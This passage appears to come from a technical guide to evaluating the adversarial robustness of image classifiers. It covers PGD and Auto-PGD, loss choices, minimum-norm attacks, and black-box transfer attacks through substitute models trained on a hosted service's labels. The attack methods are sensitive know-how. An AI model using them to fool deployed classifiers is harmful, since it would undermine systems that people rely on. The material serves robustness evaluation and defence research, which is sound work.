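After the first step, the second gradient entry has changed sign, so $b$ reverses direction. The third step would move $a$ to 0.6, but the projection returns it to 0.4. The score is now negative, so the attack has succeeded. FGSM would have moved to (0.4, 0.4) in one step, where the score is 0.54, higher than at the start.

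Whether PGD succeeds here depends on the step size. With a fixed step of 0.4, it alternates between (0, 0) and (0.4, 0.4) forever and never finds the misclassified point.

The starting point also matters. A run that begins at (−0.3, 0.3) moves to the corner (−0.4, 0.4) and stays there, because every small move away from it raises the score. The score at that corner is 0.06, so the attack fails even though the image is not robust. If the steps are very small, about 36% of uniformly random starting points lead to this corner, but five independent starts would all miss the adversarial example only 0.6% of the time. Evaluators therefore restart PGD from several random points within the budget and count the image as broken if any run succeeds.

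In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) looked for poor local maxima that could trap PGD in real networks. They ran it on individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images from 100,000 random starting points each. The loss rose steadily, levelled off after a small number of steps, and ended at very similar values from all the starts. The end points were about as far apart as random points within the budget, which showed that there were many local maxima, nearly all of them about equally good.

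Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much better maxima than PGD. This has held up fairly well for their own networks. Croce and Hein later ran a stronger mix of attacks on the CIFAR-10 model that Mądry's group had published, and lowered its robust accuracy from the reported 47.0% to 44.0%. However, the conjecture applies to a given loss and does not cover whether maximising that loss is a good way to find adversarial examples. On some other defences, the choice of loss changed the result by tens of percentage points.

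### Which loss to climb

The standard choice is the cross-entropy loss that trained the network. Its gradient with respect to the input is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits:

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i.$$

All the weights shrink towards zero as the classifier becomes more confident in the correct class. In exact arithmetic, this doesn't affect an ℓ∞ attack that uses only the sign of each gradient component. But a computer rounds a small enough component to exactly zero, which leaves the attack without a sign to use.

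Suppose the logits are (10, 8, 5) and the first class is correct. Its probability is 0.876, so the weight $1-p_y$ is about 0.12, and the attack works normally. The network's owner can multiply all the logits by 100 by scaling the last layer. This doesn't change their order for any input, so the classifier makes the same decisions and is exactly as robust as before. But the probability of the second class is now about $e^{-200}$, or $10^{-87}$, and the smallest positive number in single precision, the usual number format, is about $10^{-45}$. The computer rounds the wrong classes' probabilities to 0 and the correct one to 1. Every weight in the gradient is then zero, so PGD stays at its starting point.

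Two other losses avoid the probabilities and work on the logits directly. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) margin is the largest wrong logit minus the correct one:

$$\mathrm{CW} = \max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y.$$

It is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Croce and Hein proposed a second one, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

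where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Dividing by their difference cancels any scaling. It also makes the attack favour inputs where the top two logits are close together and the third is well below them. The formula needs at least three classes.

| Quantity, in single precision | Logits (10, 8, 5) | Logits (1000, 800, 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.13 | 0 |
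| Weight $1-p_y$ in its gradient | 0.12 | 0 |
| CW margin | −2 | −200 |
| DLR | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The CW margin loss still has a usable gradient here, because the scaling multiplies the gradient by 100 without changing its sign. Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could in principle still make this loss fail.

They also found this effect in a published defence, a CIFAR-10 classifier by Atzmon and colleagues. They ran 100 iterations of PGD on the cross-entropy loss at a budget of 0.031, after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every gradient entry was zero and the attack achieved very little. Dividing the logits doesn't change the classifier's decisions, but it restored the gradients and gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

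In their other runs on this classifier, which has a clean accuracy of 81.3%, PGD with the cross-entropy loss left 78.9% accuracy, while the best version of PGD with the CW margin left 40.2%. An evaluator who used only cross-entropy would have overstated robust accuracy by almost 39 percentage points. DLR did slightly worse than the margin here, leaving about 44%, so a loss that ignores scaling isn't always the best one. Across all the classifiers they tested under ℓ∞ budgets, however, the margin was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

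Another remedy keeps the cross-entropy loss but first divides the logits by the gap between the two largest, treating that gap as a constant when computing the gradient. Both sets of logits in the example become (5, 4, 2.5), so the weight on the correct class is 0.31 for both. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, credit earlier work with this loss, called MIFPE, and report that 100 iterations with it gave results comparable to 4,900 iterations of AutoAttack, a widely used suite of attacks. MIFPE doesn't help against every defence either. On one they studied, which has extra output classes, it was a weaker attack than ordinary PGD, leaving 63.1% robust accuracy compared with 60.6%.

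### Auto-PGD: choosing the step size automatically

The attacker must choose a step size for PGD, and no fixed value suits every classifier. Croce and Hein tried steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on the same set of defences. On one CIFAR-10 defence, the measured robust accuracy was 17.0% with the smallest step and 4.4% with the largest, while on another it was 7.3% and 17.2%. Running more iterations doesn't make up for a bad step size, because the loss tends to level off early whatever the step size.

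Their Auto-PGD adjusts the step size during the run, so the user sets only the number of iterations. It works like this:

1. The first step has size 2ε. Under an ℓ∞ budget, a step that long carries every value with a nonzero gradient to the edge of its allowed range, so the early iterations explore widely.
2. Each later update first computes an ordinary PGD step, giving a point $z^{(k+1)}$. It then moves 75% of the way towards that point and adds 25% of the previous move, which is called momentum:

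$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(k)} + 0.75\,\big(z^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}\big) + 0.25\,\big(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)}\big)\Big).$$

3. At fixed checkpoints, the algorithm decides whether to halve the step size. With 100 iterations, the checkpoints come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so they get closer together as the run goes on.
4. It halves the step if the loss rose in fewer than 75% of the iterations since the last checkpoint. At the first checkpoint, for example, the loss must have risen in at least 17 of the 22 iterations for the step to stay the same.
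5. It also halves the step if the last checkpoint left it unchanged and the best loss so far hasn't improved since then. This catches runs that go round in circles.
6. After each halving, the search restarts from the point with the highest loss found so far.

If one of the two conditions holds at every checkpoint, the step shrinks to ε/64 by the last few iterations, and the run moves from a wide search to fine adjustments around its best point.

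On the two-value example, Auto-PGD's first step of 0.8 reaches (0.4, 0.4), the same corner where FGSM fails. Plain PGD with that step size would jump between this corner and the opposite one forever. Momentum shortens the jumps, so the next points are (−0.1, −0.1), (0.15, 0.15) and (0.4, −0.2). The last is the adversarial example that PGD found with a well-chosen step size.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, using the three step sizes with and without momentum, on 43 classifiers trained for ℓ∞ robustness. They gave every attack 100 iterations and five restarts. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 classifiers with the cross-entropy loss, 37 with the CW margin and 35 with DLR. This comparison is demanding because the best version could differ between classifiers, and an evaluator would have to run all six to find it. The table gives the average robust accuracy over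 the 43 classifiers, where lower means a stronger attack.

| Loss | Best single version of PGD (momentum, step ε/4) | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| CW margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy with either of the other losses lowers the average by more than 4 points, while replacing PGD with Auto-PGD lowers it by only 1 or 2. An evaluator who has time to improve either the loss or the attack algorithm, but not both, should improve the loss.

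Auto-PGD did worse than fixed-step PGD mainly on classifiers where the very long step of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein suspect that these defences distort the loss so badly that PGD with such a step amounts to an informed random search. On one of them, PGD on the cross-entropy loss left 57.3% accuracy and Auto-PGD left 62.0%. Both figures were far too high, since a targeted version of Auto-PGD with the DLR loss left only 37.3%.

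### Searching for the smallest change

The attacks described so far work within a fixed perturbation budget. Minimum-norm attacks, which provide the distances for a robustness curve, require a different kind of search.

The Carlini–Wagner attack handles the two aims, a small change and a wrong answer, by adding them together. In its ℓ2 version, with a target class $t$, it minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big), \qquad x' = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w) + 1\big).$$

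The attacker optimises over $w$, which can take any value, and the tanh function keeps every pixel value of $x'$ between 0 and 1 without clipping. The second term falls until the target class has the largest logit by a margin of κ, which is zero if the attacker just wants the smallest change. The constant $c$ balances the two terms. If it is too small, the attack barely alters the image and the classifier still labels it correctly, while too large a value makes the change bigger than necessary. The attacker finds a good value by binary search, rerunning the optimisation for each value tried.

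*Feature Squeezing* (2017) explains that the attack gets past defensive distillation, an early defence, because it works with logits, not probabilities. It also describes versions for other norms. The ℓ∞ version lowers a threshold on the largest change until it finds no solution. The ℓ0 version repeatedly runs the ℓ2 attack and freezes the pixels that matter least, until the attack fails with the remaining pixels.

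The repeated runs make the attack slow. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which Croce and Hein introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), has no constant to search for. It uses the formula for the distance to a linear classifier's boundary, which is the score divided by a norm of the weights. For the three-value linear classifier in the first section, this distance is 1.2/3.5 = 0.343 in the ℓ∞ norm and 1.2/2.29 = 0.524 in the ℓ2 norm. FAB treats the network as linear around the current point, moves to the nearest boundary of that linear approximation while staying close to the original image, and repeats with new gradients.

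FAB uses gradients of the logits, so rescaling them doesn't weaken the attack, and it reduced the Atzmon classifier's accuracy to 40.7%. Its basic form needs a gradient for every class at each iteration, which takes too much computation with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Croce and Hein therefore use a targeted form that considers one wrong class at a time. FAB also works poorly against randomised classifiers because it stops on or very near the decision boundary, where a little noise can make the classification correct again.

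In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues adapted Auto-PGD to this task. Their algorithm, APGDmin, gives each image its own budget and changes it during the run. The starting budget comes from the same linear estimate that FAB uses. In the two-value example, that estimate is 0.5/1.5 = 0.333, while the true smallest change is 0.297. The algorithm shrinks the budget towards the smallest successful change so far whenever the current point fools the classifier, and otherwise lets the budget grow. These adjustments get smaller over time, and the step size grows and shrinks with the budget. At checkpoints, APGDmin can halve the step size and return to the best adversarial example so far, just as Auto-PGD can halve its step size and return to the point with the highest loss.

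Minimum-norm attacks can be as strong as fixed-budget ones even at a single budget. Scionis and colleagues combined several minimum-norm solvers and compared the result with AutoAttack on 13 classifiers that they had not used to choose the combination. Robust accuracy under the combined attack was on average 1.5 points lower than under AutoAttack at the customary ℓ2 budgets and 0.2 points higher at the customary ℓ∞ budgets. An evaluator who wants the full curve of robust accuracy against budget therefore loses very little attack strength by using minimum-norm attacks, but a claim about one ℓ∞ budget is probably still best tested with a fixed-budget attack as well.

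### Iterations, restarts and targeted runs

A reasonable start is 100 iterations of Auto-PGD, which the evaluator should then increase until the result stops changing. *Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm* (2020) gives an example with the Carlini–Wagner attack. It used 10 binary search steps and 500 iterations, or up to 5,000 gradient steps per image, because further iterations no longer reduced the size of the perturbations.

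Extra computing time usually does more good in targeted runs than in further restarts. Croce and Hein compared five untargeted restarts of Auto-PGD on the DLR loss with nine targeted runs, one for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. For a target class $t$, the loss becomes

$$-\,\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2}.$$

On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted runs gave a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted runs for 35 of 36 classifiers. The difference was typically 1 to 3 points, but one classifier's robust accuracy fell from 48.4% to 35.9%. The targeted attack used more computation, with nine runs against five, which may explain some of the smaller differences but hardly that drop. On MNIST, the untargeted attack more often gave the lower accuracy.

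Using many restarts can make PGD about as strong as targeted Auto-PGD, but it takes far more iterations. The developers of one CIFAR-10 defence measured a robust accuracy of 52.81% using a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations, or 36,000 iterations per image. Nine targeted runs of Auto-PGD, with 900 iterations in total, gave 52.85%. A sensible plan is one untargeted run with the cross-entropy loss, then targeted runs with DLR on the images that are still classified correctly, and then a few restarts.

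To check whether an attack has converged, the evaluator can record the best loss so far for each image and plot its average, along with the measured robust accuracy, against the number of iterations. Both curves should be flat well before the end of the run. Auto-PGD spreads its exploration over its whole iteration budget, so its loss rises more slowly in a run of 1,000 iterations than in a run of 100, but ends higher. For this attack, the evaluator should instead compare the final results of separate runs, for example with 100, 200 and 400 iterations.

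When more passes stop lowering the measured robust accuracy, that shows only that this attack has reached its limit, and a different attack may still lower it. On one ImageNet classifier under the usual ℓ∞ budget, Scionis and colleagues' combination of attacks gave a robust accuracy of 33.7% with 4,000 passes per image, 33.6% with 8,000 and 33.1% with 12,000. AutoAttack gave 32.2% with about 3,200.

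Results that don't change at all with the attack's settings are a stronger warning. On the Atzmon classifier, all six versions of PGD with the cross-entropy loss gave exactly 78.94%, although their step sizes differed by a factor of 20. A working attack would almost never give identical results across such different step sizes. The evaluator should count how many gradient entries are zero and try another loss before trusting the number.

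## Building a substitute classifier and attacking through it

All the attacks in the previous section need the target's gradients, which someone who can only send inputs to a classifier over the internet doesn't have. That attacker can instead mount a transfer attack by training a substitute model for the same task, running a gradient attack on it and sending the altered inputs to the target. This works to the extent that the substitute and the target make the same mistakes. The 2013 experiment on malicious PDF files already included a version of this attack, with a substitute trained on 100 labelled files.

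### Training a substitute from the target's labels

Training a good classifier usually takes a large labelled dataset, which an outsider may not have. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed how to manage with a handful of images. Their attacker knows nothing about the target's architecture, parameters or training data, and sees only the predicted class for each input sent to it. The algorithm runs as follows:

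1. Collect a small starting set $S_0$ of inputs that are typical of the task. For handwritten digits, ten images of each digit are enough.
2. Choose an architecture for the substitute that suits the type of input, such as a convolutional network for images.
3. Send every new input in the current set $S_\rho$ to the target and record the label $\tilde{O}(x)$ that it returns.
4. Train the substitute $F$ from scratch on these inputs and labels.
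5. Make one new input from each existing one and add the new inputs to the set:

$$S_{\rho+1} = S_\rho \cup \{\, x + \lambda \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(J_F(x)[\tilde{O}(x)]\big) : x \in S_\rho \,\}.$$

6. Go back to step 3 with the larger set, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

Step 5, the important one, uses the Jacobian $J_F$, a table of derivatives with one row per class. Each row gives the rate at which the substitute's output for that class changes with each input value. The attacker takes the row for the class that the target assigned and moves every pixel value by λ (0.1 in most of the experiments) in the direction that raises the substitute's output for that class. The new image therefore differs from the old one in a way that affects the substitute's output, and the target's label for it confirms or corrects what the substitute has learned.

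Papernot and colleagues first tried a simpler method, sending the target random Gaussian noise. Substitutes trained on the resulting labels did not learn the task, probably because noise looks nothing like the inputs the target was built for. A digit classifier has to assign one of its ten classes even to an image of static, but that label reveals very little about how it distinguishes a 3 from an 8.

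After the last round, the attacker runs an ordinary gradient attack on the substitute. This takes no further queries, so the attacker can craft any number of adversarial examples.

### What the substitute has to get right

The substitute doesn't need to be an accurate copy of the target. The linear classifier from the first section has weights (2, −1, 0.5) and gives the example input a score of 1.2. If the attacker's substitute has weights (0.9, −0.7, −0.1), all three weights have the wrong size and the third also has the wrong sign. A gradient sign step on the substitute moves the first value down and the other two up, which lowers the target's score by 2ε + ε − 0.5ε = 2.5ε. The target's decision flips at ε = 0.48, compared with 0.343 for an attacker who knows the true weights. If the third sign had also been right, the transfer attack would have been exactly as strong as the white-box attack,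 whatever the sizes of the substitute's weights.

Papernot and colleagues looked for the same agreement in neural networks. They computed the sign of the loss gradient at each pixel for a target and several substitutes, and tested whether the target's signs were statistically independent of each substitute's. The test statistic was between 61,403 and 88,813 for the trained pairs and 596 for a pair of random sign patterns, so the signs were clearly related. They agreed most often at the centre of the image, where the digit is, and agreement increased as the substitute was trained. But the statistic is a poor guide to how well an attack will transfer, since the substitute with the lowest value produced the most transferable examples of the nine substitutes compared.

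### The cost in queries

Each round doubles the set, and labeling each input takes one query. From 100 starting images, the attacker has used 200 queries after one round, 800 after three and 6,400 after six. Ten rounds would take 102,400 queries, more than the 60,000 images in the MNIST training set. That many queries would be expensive if the service charges for each one, and a service that watches for unusual traffic could detect them.

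Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, cut the cost with reservoir sampling, a way of drawing a fixed number κ of items at random in one pass through a list. It keeps the first κ items. When it reaches a later item, the $i$-th counting from the start of the list, it puts that item in place of a randomly chosen kept one with probability κ/$i$. At the end, every item has had the same chance of selection. (An attacker who knows how long the list is could use any other random draw.)

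The attacker lets the set double for the first σ rounds and afterwards extends only κ randomly chosen inputs per round. Starting from $n$ inputs, ρ rounds then cost

$$n \cdot 2^{\sigma} + \kappa(\rho - \sigma)$$

queries. With $n$ = 100, σ = 3 and κ = 400, ten rounds take 800 + 2,800 = 3,600 queries instead of 102,400.

The same paper changed the sign of λ every few rounds. Steps that always go the same way eventually push pixel values out of range, and clipping then undoes them. A negative step also lowers the substitute's output for the assigned class and so moves the input towards the decision boundary, where new labels are probably most useful. After nine rounds, a substitute network trained without either change agreed with a target network on 78.0% of test digits. Alternating the sign raised this to 89.3%. Adding reservoir sampling lowered agreement to 82.9%, which was still better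 than the original method and took a small fraction of the queries.

### The experiments on hosted classifiers

To test the attack on a model whose inner workings they did not know, Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits to MetaMind, a company whose service trained neural networks automatically. After 36 hours they got access to a classifier with 94.97% accuracy, which returned only labels. They then built two substitutes over six rounds, one from 150 MNIST test images and the other from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, and attacked both with the one-step gradient sign method at ε = 0.3.

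| Starting set | Queries after six rounds | Substitute's accuracy | Altered digits that MetaMind's classifier got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 MNIST test images | 9,600 | 81.20% | 84.24% |
| 100 hand-drawn digits | 6,400 | 67.00% | 78.72% |

The second substitute misclassified a third of ordinary digits, yet the attack through it was almost as effective. This result also shows that the attack did not need starting images from the same collection as the target's training data.

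For the traffic-sign experiment, the researchers trained the target themselves, on 35,000 pictures of 43 kinds of German sign. They then trained substitutes starting from 500 or 1,000 pictures and used them to make altered signs. At ε = 0.3, the target misclassified 64.24% to 69.03% of these signs. More than 98% fooled the substitute, so around a third of those did not fool the target. The query count is less impressive here, because doubling 1,000 pictures six times requires 64,000 labels, nearly twice as many as the target's own training set contained.

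To attack Amazon and Google, Papernot and colleagues again uploaded MNIST and had each company's service train a classifier on it. Both classifiers reached about 92% accuracy. Each substitute started from 100 test images and was either a neural network or a logistic regression model, which is linear and takes much less compute to train. The table shows the share of 10,000 altered digits that each service misclassified at ε = 0.3.

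| Queries | Substitute | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | Logistic regression | 96.19% | 88.94% |
| 800 | Neural network | 87.44% | 84.50% |
| 6,400 | Logistic regression | 96.43% | 92.05% |
| 6,400 | Neural network | 96.78% | 97.17% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | Logistic regression | 95.83% | 97.72% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | Neural network | 95.68% | 91.57% |

The linear substitute probably did so well against Amazon because Amazon's model was linear too. The researchers learned from the company's documentation that the service used multinomial logistic regression, but they never learned what kind of model Google used.

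These results mattered because they showed that keeping a model's parameters secret doesn't protect it. The measurements themselves are now mostly of historical interest. The targets were weak classifiers for tiny images, mostly grey digits of 28 by 28 pixels, and an ordinary convolutional network classifies more than 99% of those digits correctly. A budget of 0.3 lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to 76 of its 255 steps, almost ten times the 8/255 now customary on CIFAR-10. The percentages also include digits that the targets would have misclassified without an attack, about 5% for MetaMind and 8% for the other two. The results don't show that 800 queries are enough to copy a modern image classifier.

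### Other ways to get a substitute

Querying the target for labels is the right method when the attacker has almost no data. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) lists several alternatives. The attacker can train on the target's training dataset, if it is public, or on similar data. An attacker who can't send any queries can combine several models, hoping that an input that fools all of them will also fool the unknown target.

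For common tasks, the attacker may not have to train a classifier. Researchers have published many classifiers trained on ImageNet, and since 2017 most researchers studying transfer attacks have downloaded some of these to use as substitutes. These include adversarially trained models, which Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, describe as increasingly popular for this purpose.

An evaluator testing their own classifier usually has its training data, so the easiest option is to train a second model on the same data, which also gives the attack a good chance of succeeding. This is a fair test only if, under the threat model, the attacker has that data or something close to it. If the attacker is assumed to have only query access, the evaluator should count and report the queries, as Papernot and colleagues did.

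The substitute's architecture also makes some difference. Papernot and colleagues compared nine architectures on MNIST at ε = 0.4 and called the effect limited, although the share of altered digits that fooled the target ranged from 43% to 76%. The three substitutes without convolutional layers did worst, and the one with the target's architecture did best. More generally, Kurakin and colleagues report that the share of adversarial examples that transfer ranges from a few percent to almost all, depending on the two models and the dataset.

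### Crafting examples that transfer

More iterations can make an attack transfer less well, so the white-box advice to keep iterating until the result stops changing can be wrong for transfer attacks. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet network, with repeated gradient sign steps and tested the resulting images on other networks. As iterations increased from one to ten, the attack became stronger against Inception v3 but gradually less successful against the other networks.

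They explain this with an analogy between crafting an adversarial example and training a model. A single step underfits because it treats the loss as linear over the whole budget, while many steps overfit to details of the substitute's decision boundary that other networks don't share. The methods below all aim to keep the strength of many steps without overfitting.

**Momentum.** Dong and colleagues add up the gradients from all the steps so far and move along the sign of the total:

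$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

Dividing by the ℓ1 norm gives each step's gradient equal weight, and with μ = 1, the value that worked best, old gradients keep their full weight. Suppose the scaled gradient at one pixel is 0.5, then 0.3, then −0.2. The plain attack moves the pixel up twice and then down. With momentum, the running totals are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6, so the pixel moves up all three times. Dong and colleagues measured that successive updates point in more similar directions with momentum, and they think this helps the search get past small regions of error that exist only in the substitute. They also mention another possible explanation, which is that steps in a consistent direction produce a change with a larger ℓ2 length within the same ℓ∞ budget, and larger changes may transfer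 better.

**Random input transformations.** *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) borrows from data augmentation, which trains a network on randomly altered pictures so that it doesn't memorise them. At each iteration, with probability 0.5, the attack enlarges the 299-pixel image to a random size below 330 pixels and randomly pads it with zeros to 330, then computes the gradient through this transformation. Such a gradient does little to reinforce changes that work only when every pixel lines up exactly with the substitute's filters, so the attack has to find changes less specific to the substitute.

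Xie and colleagues compared the methods on 5,000 ImageNet images that all their networks classified correctly. They used Inception v3 as the substitute and a budget of 15/255. The last column is for a version of Inception v3 trained partly on adversarial examples crafted on other networks.

| Attack on Inception v3 | Inception v3 itself | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
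|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 64.6% | 23.5% | 21.7% | 8.0% |
| Repeated steps | 99.9% | 14.8% | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| Repeated steps, random resizing | 99.9% | 35.5% | 21.4% | 5.5% |
| Repeated steps, momentum | 99.9% | 36.6% | 27.5% | 8.9% |
| Both | 99.9% | 63.9% | 47.9% | 14.3% |

In the white-box column, four of the attacks look equally good on the substitute, but their success on Inception v4 varies by a factor of four. The two changes also work well together, which suggests that they correct different kinds of overfitting.

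Random resizing has since become close to a default setting, but Jiang and Chen found in June 2026 that it can lower an attack's success. They kept the attack fixed, with momentum and a budget of 16/255, and changed only the substitute. With an ordinary ResNet-50, resizing at every step raised average success over four ImageNet targets from 44.0% to 58.6%. With an adversarially trained substitute, it lowered success from 76.0% to 65.7%. Their candidate explanation is that resizing helps by averaging out noise in the gradient but hurts by shifting the gradient away from the one the attacker wants. An adversarially trained network's gradients have little noise to average out, so only the harm remains. On CIFAR-100 resizing made almost no difference, so the pattern may not hold everywhere. An evaluator can avoid having to choose by crafting examples both with and without resizing, and counting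 an image as broken if either version fools the target.

**Averaging over models.** With $K$ substitutes, the attacker can average their logits and attack the result as if it were one network:

$$z(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, z_k(x), \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

A change that fools several networks at once is less likely to rely on a quirk of any of them. In the training analogy, attacking more networks is like training on more data. Dong and colleagues tested this by holding out one of four ImageNet networks as the target and attacking the other three together, with momentum and a budget of 16/255. When they averaged the three networks' logits, the examples fooled Inception v3 87.9% of the time, compared with 69.8% for examples made on the best single substitute. Averaging the probabilities gave 83.3% and averaging the losses gave 81.9%. Averaging logits also worked best against the other three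 targets. Against adversarially trained targets, the attack succeeded only 23% to 40% of the time, even though the six substitutes included other adversarially trained networks.

This combination of momentum and averaged logits won both attack tracks of a competition at the machine-learning conference NIPS in 2017. Entrants could not query the defences, and the budgets ranged from 4/255 to 16/255. According to Kurakin and colleagues, the winning untargeted attack succeeded 78% of the time on average over all the defences, compared with 35% for a one-step baseline, but only 14% of the time against the defence that resisted it best. The conditions somewhat favoured the winners, since one of the eight networks they attacked was the organisers' baseline defence, which other entrants may well have built on. In the targeted track, the winners saw no transfer, so they attacked several commonly used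 networks directly and succeeded 40% of the time.

Researchers have since proposed dozens more crafting methods, but most of the published success rates were measured on undefended targets. Djilani and colleagues tested one of the strongest methods, which attacks many slight variations of a single substitute, and found that its success rate fell from 87.39% to 2.17% against an adversarially trained ImageNet model from 2020.

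### Why hiding the gradients did not help

Some early defences made a classifier's gradients useless to an attacker while barely changing its decisions, an effect known as gradient masking. The rescaled logits in the previous section are a simple example, because rescaling stops a cross-entropy attack but leaves every label unchanged. An attacker who trains a substitute sees only those labels, so they would collect the same training set from the masked classifier as from the original and end up with the same substitute. The substitute has normal gradients, and its adversarial examples work as well against the masked classifier as against the original.

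Papernot and colleagues tested this on defensive distillation, a defence that four of them had helped to invent. It trains a network so that its gradients are very small around the training points. On MNIST, the one-step attack failed when they ran it directly on the distilled network with full access to its parameters, but it succeeded through a substitute at all three strengths of distillation they tried.

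The target doesn't need to have gradients. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar training image, has no useful gradient, but in the 2016 experiments by Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, a substitute network agreed with one on 82% of test digits. Decision trees were harder to imitate, with 49% agreement.

Adversarial training gave a more mixed result. Papernot and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers on one-step adversarial examples, then ran one-step attacks on them, both directly and through a substitute. The table shows the share of altered digits that each classifier got wrong.

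| Budget in training | Budget in attack | Papernot and colleagues: direct attack | Attack through a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

Training at 0.15 had partly masked the gradients. The direct attacker knew everything about the classifier but still did much worse than an attacker who had only its labels, which shouldn't happen if the gradients are useful. An evaluator who ran only the direct attack at 0.3 would have reported an error rate of about 10%, when the true rate was at least 38.54%.

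Training at 0.3 seems to have moved the decision boundaries themselves, because both attacks failed at that budget. But both were single-step attacks, the kind the classifier had seen in training, so the experiment doesn't show how it would have done against projected gradient descent.

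## How transfer results depend on the substitute and the target

At a budget of 0.3, the substitute attack in the last experiment fooled one adversarially trained digit classifier on 38.54% of images and another on only 1.31%. The success rate of a transfer attack always depends on two models. If $\delta_f(x)$ is the change that the attacker crafts for input $x$ on the substitute $f$, the success rate on the target $g$ over $N$ inputs is

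$$T(f \to g) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\,g(x_i + \delta_f(x_i)) \ne y_i\,\big].$$

A white-box attack is the special case where $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

In 2016, Papernot and colleagues measured how often adversarial examples crafted on one MNIST model fooled another. They split the training digits into five separate sets of 10,000 and trained one model of each kind on each set. Examples crafted on one logistic regression model fooled the other four more than 94% of the time. Between neural networks, the rate could be as low as 49%, even though all five had the same architecture. Examples transferred less often between models of the same kind when those models were support vector machines, decision trees or nearest-neighbour classifiers.

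The researchers then trained one model of each kind on all 50,000 digits and tried every combination of source and target. The decision tree misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of the altered digits, depending on the source, and the neural network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27%. The support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the examples crafted on logistic regression, and a majority vote of all five models still misclassified 44.14% of them.

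These figures are more useful for comparing targets than for comparing sources. The researchers tuned most of the attacks to make changes of similar size, averaging 11.5% in the ℓ1 norm, but the attack on decision trees couldn't be tuned this way, and its changes averaged 1.05%. Examples crafted on the tree may therefore have transferred badly just because the changes were so small. The low rates for neural networks also don't establish that neural networks resist transfer. A team that included some of the same researchers crafted digits on a purpose-built substitute, with a slightly higher limit on the size of the changes, and MetaMind's hosted network misclassified 84% of them.

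### Why adversarial examples transfer

One explanation for transfer is that models trained for the same task end up with similar decision boundaries, so a change that crosses one boundary tends to cross the others. Djilani and colleagues credit this explanation to Liu and colleagues (2017). It suggests that an attacker should go well past the substitute's boundary, because the target's may be a little further away. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) report results that fit this. They attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network through a substitute trained on the same images. A momentum attack, which can use the full perturbation budget, left the target with 25.9% accuracy on the altered images. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the substitute, left it with 98.6%.

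A second explanation, which Djilani and colleagues trace to Demontis and colleagues (2019), concerns the gradients of the two models and the smoothness of the loss. A short calculation shows why gradients matter. Let $L$ be the target's loss and $\hat L$ the substitute's. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker takes one step of length ε along the substitute's gradient, $\hat\delta = \varepsilon\,\nabla \hat L / \|\nabla \hat L\|_2$. To a first approximation, the target's loss then rises by

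$$\hat\delta^{\top}\nabla L \;=\; \varepsilon\, S\, R, \qquad S = \|\nabla L\|_2, \qquad R = \frac{\nabla \hat L^{\top}\,\nabla L}{\|\nabla \hat L\|_2\,\|\nabla L\|_2}.$$

$S$ is the size of the target's gradient and depends only on the target. $R$ is the alignment, the cosine of the angle between the substitute's gradient and the target's, and depends on both models. A white-box attacker has $R = 1$ and raises the loss by ε$S$, so $R$ is the fraction of that increase that a transfer attack achieves.

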